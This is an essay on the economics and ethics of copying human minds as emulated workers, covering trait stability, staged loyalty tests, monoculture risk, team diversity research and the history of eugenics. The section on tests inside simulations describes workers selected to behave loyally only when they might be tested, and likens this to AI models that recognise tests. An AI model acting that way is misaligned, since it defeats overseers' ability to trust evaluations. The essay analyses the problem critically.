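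*Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) describes Fleeson's own studies, in which people carried a small computer for a few weeks and rated several times a day how extraverted, agreeable or conscientious they were being. The typical person's ratings varied more from one occasion to the next than people's averages differed from one another. Yet each person's average in one week correlated at about 0.9 with their average in another week. By the Spearman-Brown formula, weekly averages of five ratings a day would correlate that strongly if single ratings correlated at 0.2.

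Fleeson therefore describes a trait as a distribution of behaviour with a stable centre and a wide spread. He also found that people differ reliably in how wide the spread is, which would matter to an employer of copies. Suppose two templates have the same average docility, and a copy of either refuses an order whenever its docility falls at least 3 points below that average. If docility follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, a copy refuses about once in 740 occasions. With a standard deviation of 0.75 points, it refuses about once in 32,000, yet the two would look almost the same in a short trial.

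### Why the trials need to differ

Fleeson's 0.9 is too high for a copy that moves to a new job. Two ordinary weeks contain much the same mixture of home, work and friends, but the move changes that mixture. Epstein warned that averaging the wrong things together can lose information and make predictions worse.

Testing workers by copying them on the job can lead to this mistake, because the cheapest way to run a thousand trials is to repeat one trial a thousand times. As an invented example, suppose 20% of the variation in how workers respond to orders comes from their general docility, 30% from lasting reactions to particular kinds of situation, and 50% from passing influences such as mood. Workers' responses in two different kinds of situation then correlate at 0.2, as before.

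| Trials of each template | Correlation with its average behaviour across all kinds of situation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 in one kind of situation | 0.63 |
| 5, each in a different kind | 0.75 |
| 30, each in a different kind | 0.94 |

Five varied trials are a better test of whether a template will keep its traits in new situations than a thousand identical trials in the same office. Repeating a trial averages out the effect of the template's mood, but the results still reflect its reaction to that particular office.

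### Docile with one boss and defiant with another

Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, treat these lasting reactions as part of personality. Observers at a summer camp watched children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each over six weeks. They recorded how each child behaved when a peer teased or approached them, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. The researchers compared each child with the others in the same kind of situation, then checked whether the child's pattern across situations in one set of occasions matched the pattern in another set. If only general traits mattered, these patterns would be noise and would not match.

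One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than average when a peer approached in a friendly way. That child's two patterns correlated at 0.89, and another child's at 0.49. The two cases are illustrations, and each pattern has only five points, so neither correlation is a safe estimate for the typical child.

Mischel and Shoda describe people by *if–then* patterns, such as "she does X if A happens, but Y if B happens". Mischel gives the example of someone who is aggressive towards people he has power over and unusually friendly towards people who have power over him. He would pass a docility test given by his boss, but might bully the copies under him after a promotion. Someone with the opposite pattern would look defiant in the same test but make a gentle manager. The two could have the same average score for aggression,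 even though each consistently follows his own pattern.

Asking volunteers about themselves may not reveal whether they will keep their traits in new situations. In a study of college students by Mischel and Philip Peake, those who considered themselves consistently conscientious tended to behave the same way whenever the same kind of situation recurred. But their view of themselves was unrelated to how much their behavior varied across different kinds of situations. A volunteer who sincerely says she always cooperates may be right about every situation she has met so far, yet may not cooperate in new ones.

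Funder and Fleeson draw different lessons from much the same evidence. Funder thinks the most talkative person at a party will probably also be the most talkative in a queue at a government office. Fleeson thinks the most talkative people at a party are unlikely to be the most talkative in a seminar. If talkativeness in the two places correlates at 0.3, the most talkative of twenty guests would on average talk more than about 70% of the people in the seminar, but somebody else would probably talk the most. Likewise, the best template in one office would usually be a good one in the next, but often not the best. A small lead, such as Hanson's 3% gap between the two best workers in the world, might disappear in a different job.

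People are most predictable in situations like those they have faced before, so the evidence is weakest where an emulation's life would differ most from a human's. For example, nobody has ever taken orders from an older copy of herself, or learned that 999 copies of her also think an order is unfair. Hanson expects competition to favour personalities that are good at governing people with the same personality. That is a sensible guess, but we could not tell who has this ability from their record with other people.

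### Stability over decades and centuries

Time can also change a template's copies. *Rank-order stability*, the correlation between people's scores on a trait at two dates, measures how well people keep their rank relative to one another. In 2000 Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio combined 152 studies that followed people over time. For tests about seven years apart, they estimated rank-order stability at 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and 0.74 between 50 and 70. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Wiebke Bleidorn and colleagues also found that stability rises early in life, but they found that it levels off in young adulthood.

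Both results count against Hanson's later scans of young people, because a twenty-year-old's temperament is a poorer guide to the worker she will become. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* reports an average stability of 0.56 over the six years of a medical course. Agreeableness was the least stable trait, at 0.50, so a student who began 3 standard deviations above the class average in agreeableness would on average finish 1.5 above it, though some of the fall would come from errors in the test.

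The whole class also became more agreeable, by 0.72 standard deviations. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) estimate a rise of only 0.22 in the general population between the ages of 15 and 90, based on eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries. Conscientiousness rose by 0.48 standard deviations over the same span, while neuroticism fell by 0.40, openness by 0.54 and extraversion by 0.78. The 887 Americans they questioned expected personality to change less than almost anything else about a person, including health and income. An employer who shared this belief would test a template once and rely on the result for too long.

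Hanson expects older emulations to be more conscientious, more agreeable and less neurotic, which is consistent with these surveys. He also expects them to be more open, but in the surveys openness falls with age. Some of the human decline in openness and extraversion may come from illness and frailty, which emulations would not have.

Very few studies cover fifty years or more. Rodica Damian and colleagues (2019) found modest stability in the personality scores of 1,795 Americans between the ages of about 16 and about 66. Mathew Harris and colleagues (2016) found almost no stability between teachers' ratings of 174 Scots at 14 and new ratings of them at 77, but the sample was small and different people made the two sets of ratings.

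Hanson thinks an emulation could work for up to a few subjective centuries, far longer than this evidence covers. Estimates over such long periods depend heavily on how we assume traits change. Suppose the true stability over seven years is 0.87, allowing for some error in the tests that gave 0.74. If the losses compound, the correlation falls to about 0.35 after fifty years and 0.02 after two hundred, by which time the original choice of temperament would hardly matter. If half the variation never changes and only the rest decays, the correlation after two hundred years is still about 0.5. We can't use the fifty-year studies to choose between these assumptions because both studies began with adolescents, whose traits are less settled.

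Employers of emulations could work around the problem. Most of Hanson's workers are spurs that last a day, and Shulman's operators would keep resetting emulations to a saved loyal state. Hanson also points out that an emulation could learn about its own future by watching older copies in the same job, and an employer could watch them too. Long-term change would matter most for managers and specialists, who are valuable for what they have learned since the last saved state. It would also matter whenever the job changed and there was no older copy to watch.

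### Tests inside simulations

Hanson also expects emulations to agree to let operators sometimes place them in simulations that they cannot distinguish from reality at the time. An emulation in an unusual situation would then suspect that the situation was simulated, and he thinks this suspicion would make it especially loyal and reliable.

The argument depends on how rare the situations are. Suppose that a worker gets a real chance to steal the firm's templates once in ten thousand working days. If the operator stages nine such chances in the same period, they add less than 0.1% to her running time, but any chance she meets is now nine times as likely to be staged as real. Let *p* be the probability that a chance is real, *G* her gain from a real theft and *L* her loss if she fails a test. Even if nobody would ever catch a real thief, she gains by stealing only if

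*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*

If an emulation thinks the chance that a situation is real rather than staged is *p* = 0.1, the prize has to be worth more than nine times the penalty to justify the risk. The emulation would not suspect that an ordinary workday was staged, because an operator has little reason to stage one.

The test's first weak point is its penalty. A spur that will end by evening has little of her own to lose, so the penalty deters her only if she cares what happens to her clan. Making the clan legally liable for her would not by itself make her care.

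Some tests would also take too much labour. Hanson thinks convincing artificial characters would usually be too expensive to run in virtual reality, so an operator would need emulations to play the other people in the scene. Simulating a conspiracy of fifty workers that took three subjective years to develop would use 150 years of labour. Workers could figure this out. They would suspect that a sudden offer from a stranger was a test, but they would have good reason to think a slow plot involving many people was real. A worker who resisted a single large temptation in every test might still give in to a long series of small ones. In Milgram's experiment, the voltage rose in small steps, and somebody who had already given one shock had no obvious reason to refuse a slightly stronger one.

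The simulation must also be convincing. Hanson expects that emulations will usually be able to verify whom they are dealing with, so a test would have to fake this check or enlist the person whose identity the worker verifies. But the operator could pause the simulation to repair a mistake, or restart the worker from a moment before she noticed it.

The more serious difficulty is that the tests would reward people for behaving loyally whenever they might be in a test. In Mischel and Shoda's terms, the operator could be selecting workers with the pattern "if this may be a test, cooperate; if it is certainly real, take the money." Such a worker is perfectly reliable until she finds convincing proof that nobody is testing her. (AI models that recognise tests raise the same problem, which a later section takes up.)

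Suspicion could also do harm. A worker who thinks a fire is probably a drill may try to please an examiner instead of putting out the fire. If a manager orders her to do something cruel, she may comply because she doubts that the victim exists. Hanson's tests therefore seem best suited to preventing quick, selfish betrayals by one worker, and much less suited to rebellions, frauds that grow over years, or emergencies that call for judgment.

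### Studies that would settle it

Researchers could test much of this on people by observing several hundred volunteers many times in each of a dozen jobs, under different kinds of managers, and recording how readily they accepted orders. They would then move everyone to an unfamiliar job and check how well each person's average across the first dozen jobs predicted their average in the new one. On the invented figures used earlier, the correlation would be about 0.6. If it were close to 0.9, employers could choose a docile template once and use it anywhere. If it were close to 0.3, they would have to test for each job separately, and the if–then patterns would be more useful to them than any general score.

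A second experiment could distinguish loyalty from fear of a test. Researchers would give workers chances to take small sums of money, after telling a randomly chosen half that some of the chances were staged. Later they would convince that half that the staging had stopped. If those workers stayed honest, Hanson's tests would have produced a lasting habit. If they began to steal as often as the other half, the tests would work only while workers suspected they were being tested.

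Only emulations could provide evidence on whether traits last for centuries. An operator could start a hundred copies from one saved state, put them in different jobs and test them every subjective decade. If after a century the copies differed as much as unrelated people do, the choice of original would matter for workers who are reset to the saved state each morning, but hardly at all for those with long careers.

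## What is lost when few originals supply most workers

Even if every template kept its good qualities in every job, an economy that ran on copies of a few people could become a *monoculture*, a population so uniform that one weakness can affect nearly all of it at once. How uniform it became would depend on which people were copied and how evenly the work was divided among their clans.

A thousand founders would carry a lot of variety. If they were picked at random, they would almost certainly include someone with any given trait that one person in a hundred has. They would have about a 63% chance of including a one-in-a-thousand trait, and a 0.1% chance of including a one-in-a-million trait. Choosing the best performers instead would reduce ordinary variety very little. If conscientiousness correlates at 0.21 with performance, the top performers would be more conscientious on average, but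 their scores would still spread about 98% as widely as everyone else's. The workforce would mainly lose people with rare traits and people whom employers reject outright, such as those who refuse to work as spurs.

Unequal clan sizes would reduce variety further. Suppose one clan reached a third of the population, the most that Hanson thinks likely, and 999 others shared the rest equally. Two workers picked at random would be copies of the same person 11% of the time, as often as with nine clans of equal size.

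### Why more than one mind would survive

Different minds are best at different jobs. If aptitudes for surgery and accounting correlated at 0.5, the best surgeon among ten billion people would on average be only 3.2 standard deviations above the mean in accounting, and the best accountant would do about twice as much accounting work as she would. Even at a correlation of 0.9, the accountant would outproduce her by about 16%, far more than a clan needs to win a market.

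Training also makes copies differ. A clan could send one copy of a twenty-year-old to law school and another to medical school, and ten years later they would have different knowledge and habits. But both would probably still have many of the original's blind spots.

Some teams need members who differ from one another. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson points out that a relay coach should pick the fastest runners. But a basketball team of five copies of the best centre would have nobody suited to bringing the ball up the court. Hanson expects the members of an emulation team to be alike in social features such as age but to differ in thinking style and sources of information.

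### Why common minds would become more common

Experience with a mind makes that mind cheaper to employ. A clan of a million copies of one person has a million records of how that person learns, what they find hard and when they fail. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, an outline by the writer Gwern Branwen, lists faster, tailored training and advance knowledge of likely failures among the benefits of a world of clones. Hanson imagines clans using statistics from similar copies to coach their members through voices in their heads.

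If each doubling of a clan's size lowered its cost per worker by just 1%, a clan a thousand times larger than a newcomer would be about 10% cheaper. That is three times the lead Hanson expects the world's best worker to have over the second-best. A better mind that arrived late could therefore fail to displace an established one. Reputation would have a similar effect, since customers prefer a clan they know.

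Hardware could add to the advantage of large clans. In one variation on his main scenario, Hanson considers computers designed for particular clans. If such a design cost 5 million and saved 5 a month per copy, a clan of a million would recover the cost in a month, while a clan of a thousand would need 83 years.

These advantages apply mostly within a trade, because records of how a mind learns surgery help little in teaching it accounting. The economy would probably have many clans overall but very few in each occupation. Hospitals could then be full of one person's copies even though the workforce as a whole looked varied.

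### Errors that copies share

A client who doubts a forecast may ask for a second opinion, but a copy of the first forecaster will tend to be wrong in the same direction. Let σ² be the variance of one forecaster's error and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of the average of *n* forecasts adds up *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, then divides by *n*²:

[*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] / *n*² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

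More forecasters shrink only the second term. The table gives the variance of the average as a share of one forecaster's.

| Correlation between errors | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | 1 million forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With ρ = 0.5, using a million copies instead of one only halves the variance, which reduces the typical error by 29%. Nobody knows what ρ would be for emulations. Slips of attention might be nearly independent across copies, while a mistaken theory of how interest rates work would mislead every copy that held it. Shared errors among AI models, which a later section covers, may be the closest available evidence.

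Adding a few clans would remove most of the problem of correlated errors. Suppose errors correlate at 0.5 within a clan and 0.1 between clans, and an employer averages the forecasts of very many workers drawn equally from *k* clans. If each worker's error has variance σ², the average's error has variance σ²(0.1 + 0.4/*k*). This falls from 0.50σ² with one clan to 0.30σ² with two and 0.14σ² with ten, but a thousand clans lower it only to 0.10σ². Even if the errors of the second clan's members had 20% more variance than those of the first, an equal mix of the two would lower the variance to 0.33σ².

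Scott Page, who studies complex systems, uses a related identity in *Diversity Bonuses* (2016). The squared error of a group's average equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses, which he calls diversity. If the true value is 100 and two forecasters guess 94 and 110, their average squared error is 68 and their diversity is 64, so the group's squared error is 4. Two copies of the better forecaster would have a squared error of 36. But if the guesses were 106 and 130, diversity would rise to 144 and the group's squared error would be 324, while two copies of the better forecaster would still have 36. Different guesses help when their errors offset one another, so an employer should choose a clan for making different mistakes rather than for merely being unusual.

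### Whether varied teams beat able ones

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, Hong and Page (2004) argued that a team picked at random from a large, varied pool of intelligent agents can outperform a team of the best individuals, because the best tend to resemble one another.

One argument for diverse teams rests mainly on a simulation in which agents search for high points on a circle of 2,000 points with random heights. Each agent has three step lengths, such as 3, 7 and 11. It tries each in turn, moves whenever the new point is higher, and stops when no step helps. In a team, each agent starts where the last one stopped, until all are stuck. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) repeated this on 1,000 such circles. The nine best individuals reached an average height of 92.53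 as a team, while nine random agents reached 94.82 and won 97.6% of the time. The best agents often had the same step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also offered a theorem. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) illustrates how it works with an example. Three workers, here imagined as editors, take turns improving a draft, and the table gives the quality of each editor's version.

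| Quality of the draft received | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average returned | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Worker 1 is the best individual, but a million copies of her still average only 0.75, because each copy returns a draft that scores 0.50 unchanged. If she alternates with Worker 2, they bring every draft to 1. Workers 2 and 3 together average 0.81, which is higher than Worker 1's average, although Romaniega writes that a group without her cannot outperform her.

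In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the theorem was false as stated, because a team can get stuck between two equally good solutions. She considers the theorem trivial once a condition is added to rule out ties. It assumes that no individual always succeeds, that someone in the pool can improve any imperfect solution, and that extra copies of an agent add nothing, so the whole pool must beat any number of copies of its best member.

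Thompson also objected that an employer could apply the theorem only by making many clones of each job applicant. In her illustration, fifty agents drawn at random from six types almost certainly include all six types, but the best fifty of ten thousand agents drawn the same way are all copies of one type. Cloning applicants is absurd advice for an employer of humans, but Hanson's employers could fill fifty posts with copies of one mind.

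The assumption that copies add nothing is harder to defend. Thompson notes that ten copies of an algorithm would paint the same wall ten times, while ten people would divide up the house. Romaniega observes that, on the theorem's assumptions, a hundred copies of the mathematician Terence Tao would be no better than one at solving a famous problem. Emulated copies could agree to try different approaches and share what they found. But they would all still miss an approach that Tao would never think of, which is the kind of failure the theorem describes.

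The critics and defenders also disagree about why random teams did well in the simulation. Thompson credits randomness, because teams that scored highest on Hong and Page's measure of diversity did worse than the typical random team. Daniel Singer, in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), defends diversity as the explanation and faults the measure. It compares step lengths position by position, so it treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different even though they contain the same steps. Grim and colleagues built teams that covered as many different steps as possible, and these beat the random teams. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* rejects most of Thompson's criticisms but treats her point about randomisation as valuable.

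Covering more methods therefore explains the result better than randomness does, but the simulation makes covering them unusually easy. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) found that in nearly half of the trials the random team's members had all twelve possible step lengths between them, so the team could try every one. Real engineering problems have far more than twelve possible approaches.

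The landscapes are also random, so an agent that does well on one is no more likely to do well on the next. Grim and colleagues therefore think the "best" agents are better described as lucky. When they made nearby points similar in height, some agents did well across landscapes, and teams of the best agents narrowly beat random teams. Random teams did better again when agents had a wider choice of step lengths. Reijula and Kuorikoski likewise found that ability mattered more for small teams on simple problems, and variety more for larger teams on complex ones.

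Employers of emulations would copy people for proven, transferable skill, so the original simulation understates the case for hiring from the best clan. The type of task also matters. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites earlier research in which diversity mattered more than ability for estimating quantities, while ability usually mattered more for difficult technical problems. An investment firm would therefore have more reason than an engineering firm to hire from several clans.

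Studies of real teams find modest benefits from diversity. According to *Fostering Creativity in Intercultural and Interdisciplinary Teams*, diversity explained 10% of the variation in measures such as publications and recognition among 1,222 research teams. A later meta-analysis of 104 samples found a correlation of 0.16 between job-relevant diversity and innovation. Across 615 reports, the average correlations between team performance and demographic, job-related and cognitive diversity were all positive but below 0.1.

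These studies compare varied teams with more varied ones, and none includes a team of copies of one person. In the forecasting example, going from one clan to two cut the variance by 40%, while going from ten to a thousand helped little. Weak correlations among human teams are therefore compatible with a large loss when all the workers are copied from a single original.

How employers arrange their workers could also matter. In *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, Gomez and Lazer (2019) simulated connected problem solvers and found that it helped to mix abilities locally. In the long run, it was better to keep agents with similar knowledge together, because different knowledge then survived elsewhere in the network. Hanson's mass-market teams, whose members start and end together and mostly socialise with one another, might preserve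 knowledge this way. Each team would need members from several clans if it were to mix abilities too.

### Corn and cattle

In 1970, American farmers suffered losses because most of their corn shared a weakness. About 85% of it had a type of cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, known as "Texas". This type made the pollen sterile, so seed companies could produce hybrids without paying people to remove the tassels by hand. The mitochondrial gene that caused the sterility also made the plants vulnerable to a toxin from a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight.

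The blight spread from the South to the Corn Belt in one summer. Average US yields fell 16%, from 85.9 bushels an acre in 1969 to 72.4 in 1970, and the disease cost farmers about $1 billion. Yields recovered to 88.1 bushels in 1971, partly because the weather was better and seed companies went back to ordinary cytoplasm, which they still had in stock.

Many of the hybrids differed in their nuclear genes, so a count of varieties would have made the crop look safer than it was. A thousand clans could have the same problem if they all used one popular tweak. If a tweak that improved concentration also made workers easy to deceive, anyone who discovered this could exploit every clan at once.

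Dairy farming shows that a narrow stock can be profitable despite a serious defect. A few Holstein bulls fathered enormous numbers of cows through artificial insemination, and nearly all North American Holstein bulls now descend in the male line from one of two sires born in the 1960s. One of these sires, Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, had about 16,000 daughters and more than two million great-granddaughters. He also carried a mutation in the APAF1 gene that is harmless in a single copy but kills embryos that inherit two.

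In 2016 Heather Adams and colleagues estimated that the mutation had caused about 525,000 lost pregnancies worldwide over 35 years, at a cost of about $420 million. They estimated that the extra milk from Chief's genes was worth $30 billion over the same period, so the known loss was 1.4% of the gain. Breeders can now test for the mutation and avoid mating two carriers.

Some of a mind's flaws might stay hidden until its copies worked together. An accountant who always overlooks one kind of fraud does little harm if someone else audits her books, but if the auditor is her copy, the copy will overlook the same fraud.

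### What a market would price

The savings from uniformity can outweigh the losses from an occasional disaster. Uniform seed that saved farmers more than 0.75% of the crop's value each year would have covered a 15% loss once every twenty years. An employer might make a similar calculation about a clan, although nobody would know in advance how often it would fail.

Hiring from a second clan would be fairly cheap. If the best clan produced 3% more than the next, replacing half of its workers would reduce output by about 1.5%, or around 5% if the larger clan's experience gave it a 10% advantage. If both clans failed equally often and independently, the split would make a complete stoppage much rarer, though it would not reduce the average loss. Hospitals and power companies should pay for that protection, because losing all their workers at once is much worse than losing half of them twice.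 A common clan would also attract more fraudsters, since one successful trick would work on more victims.

Employers would probably still hedge too little. A firm that hires from the most common clan benefits from the clan's experience, while other firms share the risk of a general failure. Insurers could charge firms more for relying on one mind, as long as the insurers could identify those firms and survive a general failure.

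Other losses would not appear in anyone's accounts. People who work slowly, want long holidays or care most about an unpaid art would have few copies, even if others valued having them around. Their absence would count as a cost in the market only if somebody was willing to pay for their company or work. Hanson expects less product variety, and in Branwen's outline of a world of clones, variety falls by orders of magnitude. Customers with identical tastes might be content with this, so their spending would not show that other tastes had disappeared.

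Politics would also draw on fewer points of view. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expects a more conformist and communal society, in which most of an emulation's companions are near-copies of itself or come from established clans. *Great minds think different*, an article on preserving cognitive diversity when parents can edit genes, cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's argument that people with different cognitive styles may solve political problems better together. If employers copied only people who accept being deleted after a day's work, few emulated voters would see a reason to restrict the practice.

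### Who would keep the unused originals

Storing one file for each unused original would cost very little, since Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes. Running the originals would cost more but might still be affordable. Hanson expects running costs to rise in proportion to speed, so a thousand unemployed originals could run at human speed for the cost of one worker at a thousand times human speed.

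Scanning is the harder part, because early scans would destroy the brain and employers would pay to scan only people they hoped to use. Ordinary humans would be the reserve while they lived. If the period Hanson describes lasted only a year or two, most of the world's people would still be alive at the end, although they would be a tiny minority of all minds. Over a longer period they would die, and anyone who had never been scanned could not be recovered.

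Several groups would have reason to pay before then. Insurers and rival firms would want templates that could replace a clan after a failure. A replacement would need training, but emulations could train so quickly that recovery might be much faster than it was for corn. The leading clan would have the opposite incentive, since a stock of trained rivals would weaken its bargaining position. Families might preserve their relatives out of love, and the originals would often want to continue.

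None of these groups would be likely to preserve a poor stranger with no marketable talent. Governments or charities would probably have to do it, as they partly have with cattle. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University used old semen from a government gene bank to restore two male lines of Holsteins that commercial breeders had let die out.

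## Eugenics as a precedent and the ethics of choosing willing servants

Governments have tried before to decide which human traits should multiply. *Eugenics*, a word the English scientist Francis Galton coined in 1883, is the attempt to improve a population by influencing who has children. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), Galton traced the families of judges, statesmen, scientists and other men he considered eminent, about one man in 4,000, and found that their relatives were far more likely than other people to be eminent too. He measured ability by reputation. A judge's son also had his father's name, money and friends, so Galton could not use his figures to separate inherited talent from social advantages.

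Galton would have disliked Caplan's docile workers. As a young man he travelled through what is now Namibia with a team of oxen, and noticed that few of them could bear to leave the herd. He thought lions had produced this temperament by eating the ones that strayed. He believed most people had inherited a similarly "slavish" dependence on one another, and he hoped selective breeding would make them more self-reliant.

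### Merit as steady work

The officials who put eugenics into practice mostly favoured people who kept a job and caused no trouble. In a 1901 lecture, Galton had ranked Londoners' "civic worth" by the classes in Charles Booth's poverty survey, which depended largely on income and regular work. Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907, and more than thirty American states eventually had one. Doctors sterilised about 60,000 people under these laws, roughly a third of them in California. Harry Laughlin, who ran the Eugenics Record Office in New York, published a model law in 1922. It covered the "socially inadequate", by which he meant people who persistently failed to be useful members of society. His list included blind and epileptic people, but also orphans, tramps and paupers.

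In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough," referring to Carrie Buck, her mother and her baby daughter. The historian Paul Lombardo later showed how weak the evidence was. Buck's foster parents had sent her to a state institution after their nephew raped her and she became pregnant. Her last teacher had rated her work and conduct as very good. A social worker testified that the baby, then about seven months old, looked "not quite normal", but the girl later made her school's honour roll before she died at eight. Laughlin, who never met the family, placed them in the "shiftless, ignorant, and worthless class of anti-social whites". After the operation the institution sent Buck out to work as a domestic servant, so its staff evidently thought she could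 hold a job.

Formal tests were not much better. When American army psychologists tested recruits during the First World War, nearly half of the white draftees would have counted as feeble-minded by one common definition of the time.

Germany's sterilisation law of July 1933 listed nine conditions, including schizophrenia, hereditary blindness and severe alcoholism, but about half of the early cases were for "congenital feeble-mindedness". The historian Gisela Bock estimates that doctors sterilised about 400,000 people and that about 5,000 died, most of them women. Special courts tested people on arithmetic and general knowledge. Judges could order sterilisation even when someone answered well, because she had not proved herself in life, for example by holding a job or keeping an orderly home.

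Sweden sterilised about 63,000 people between 1935 and 1975, more than nine in ten of them women. A 1941 law added an "asocial way of life" to the permitted grounds. Most people signed a form agreeing to the operation, but some signed because an institution would not otherwise release them. A government inquiry that reported in 2000 estimated that about 21,000 people had been sterilised by force and that officials had pressured another 6,000 into agreeing.

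The programmes could not have achieved much genetically even if the officials had diagnosed everyone correctly. Suppose a condition appears only in people who inherit two copies of a gene with frequency *q*₀. If a state sterilises every affected person, the gene's frequency after *n* generations is

*q*ₙ = *q*₀ / (1 + *nq*₀)

For a condition that affects one person in 10,000, *q*₀ is 0.01, and halving the number of cases takes about 41 generations, or roughly a thousand years. Almost all copies of the gene are in healthy carriers, and the law does not apply to them. The British geneticist Reginald Punnett published a calculation of this kind in 1917, ten years before *Buck v. Bell*.

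### A sperm bank for Nobel laureates

The closest precedent for copying a few admired people is a voluntary scheme that the American geneticist Hermann Muller proposed in the 1930s, in which women could choose to have children by outstanding men through artificial insemination. He later suggested freezing the men's sperm for decades so that people could judge each donor's life calmly before using it. Muller wanted donors who were cooperative as well as intelligent. He worked on the plan with the businessman Robert Graham, but they disagreed about which traits mattered, and Muller withdrew before he died in 1967.

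Graham went ahead anyway. According to *The Genius Factory* (Plotz, 2005), he announced the Repository for Germinal Choice in February 1980 as a sperm bank whose only donors were Nobel Prize winners, and he hoped to reverse what he saw as America's genetic decline. Smithsonian magazine's *The “Nobel Prize Sperm Bank” Was Racist* notes that the high achievers he had in mind were white. Washington Monthly's *Who's Your Daddy?* (2005) says he also preferred intelligent mothers, ideally ones who qualified for Mensa, the high-IQ society.

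William Shockley, a physicist who had shared the Nobel Prize for the transistor and who promoted theories of racial inferiority, was the only donor to identify himself publicly at the time. He soon stopped donating because he feared he was too old to father healthy children, according to The New York Times Book Review's *'The Genius Factory'*. Graham then lowered his standards slightly and recruited successful scientists and businessmen who were also tall, healthy and athletic, since American parents were wary of "little eggheads". The first baby was born in 1982. When the bank closed in 1999, two years after Graham's death, its customers had had 215 children by Plotz's count, though Slate's *The Nobel Sperm Bank Celebrity* had earlier reported more than 240. No Nobel laureate fathered any of them, according to Daddy Types' *The Nobel Sperm Bank* (2005).

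In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Seminal Influence*, Plotz said the children were above average as a group, but gave most of the credit to their mothers. He argued that a woman determined enough to seek out such a bank would probably have raised a successful child with any donor. His explanation is an informed guess, because the bank's records are sealed and nobody studied a comparison group.

The breeder's equation suggests that the donors could have had some effect. If a trait has a heritability of 0.5 and a donor is 3 standard deviations above the mean, his child should on average be 0.5 × 3/2, or 0.75, standard deviations above the child the same mother would have had with an average donor. That is a noticeable gain for one family, but only about one in every 350,000 births in the United States over those years was a Repository birth, so the effect on the country was negligible.

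The bank had more influence on how people shop for donors. Plotz, quoted in Econlib (2010), says that its larger competitors expanded their donor descriptions from a few lines to dozens of pages and looked for the most gifted men they could find. Graham had wanted to improve the nation, but his customers wanted a say in what their own child would be like. Employers of emulations would likewise need only a catalogue to choose from, with no theory of human improvement.

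### What copying changes

The worst feature of the sterilisation laws was coercion, which copying doesn't require. Someone no employer wants to copy can still have as many children as before. Employers would also measure people far better than Laughlin did, because they could run trials instead of guessing from a family's reputation.

But copying is much more thorough. A copy of Graham's donor would be the full 3 standard deviations above the mean, not 0.75, and would also have his temper, his politics and his memories. Sterilisation laws prevented far fewer than one American in a thousand from having children. If a thousand clans did nearly all the work, almost everyone alive would have no descendants in the workforce, in the sense of copies. They might live comfortably on their investments for a while, but they would have no kin among the minds that ran the economy. (The section on monocultures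 considered what else might disappear with them.)

Copying would also apply the eugenicists' standard of merit automatically. Laughlin had to persuade legislators that people who could not support themselves should have no descendants. In a competitive market of emulations, unprofitable templates would disappear even if no official held them in contempt. Better measurement would not correct this, because showing in a trial that a mind is unprofitable to run does not show that its life is not worth living.

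Modern defenders of selection reject that standard. In 2001 the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed *procreative beneficence*, the principle that parents who can choose among possible children should choose the one they expect to have the best life. On this view parents decide rather than the state, and they decide for the child's sake. Michael Parker doubts that anyone can rank whole lives from best to worst. Michael Sandel fears that parents who choose their children's traits will find it harder to accept the children they get. Robert Sparrow argues that if one kind of child has the best prospects, then under the principle all parents should want that kind. He also argues that in a prejudiced society the principle favours whichever children suffer least from prejudice.

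Sparrow's objection applies even more strongly to copying, because everyone could choose copies of the same person. But even without that objection, procreative beneficence would not justify the choices of the employers Hanson and Caplan describe, because they would choose a mind for what it earns. That mind's life would be good only if good lives happened to be profitable, which Hanson expects and Bostrom doubts.

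Parents can already buy a weak form of selection. Companies add up the small effects of many genes to give each embryo created by in vitro fertilisation a *polygenic score*, and parents use the scores to decide which embryo to implant. In 2025 Nucleus Genomics began selling reports on embryos, including scores for intelligence and height, for about $6,000, and a rival, Herasight, charged up to $50,000. British clinics are not allowed to choose embryos this way, but *The Guardian* reported in December 2025 that some couples there were obtaining their embryos' genetic data and sending it to Herasight. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics said in 2024 that such tests were not ready for clinical use.

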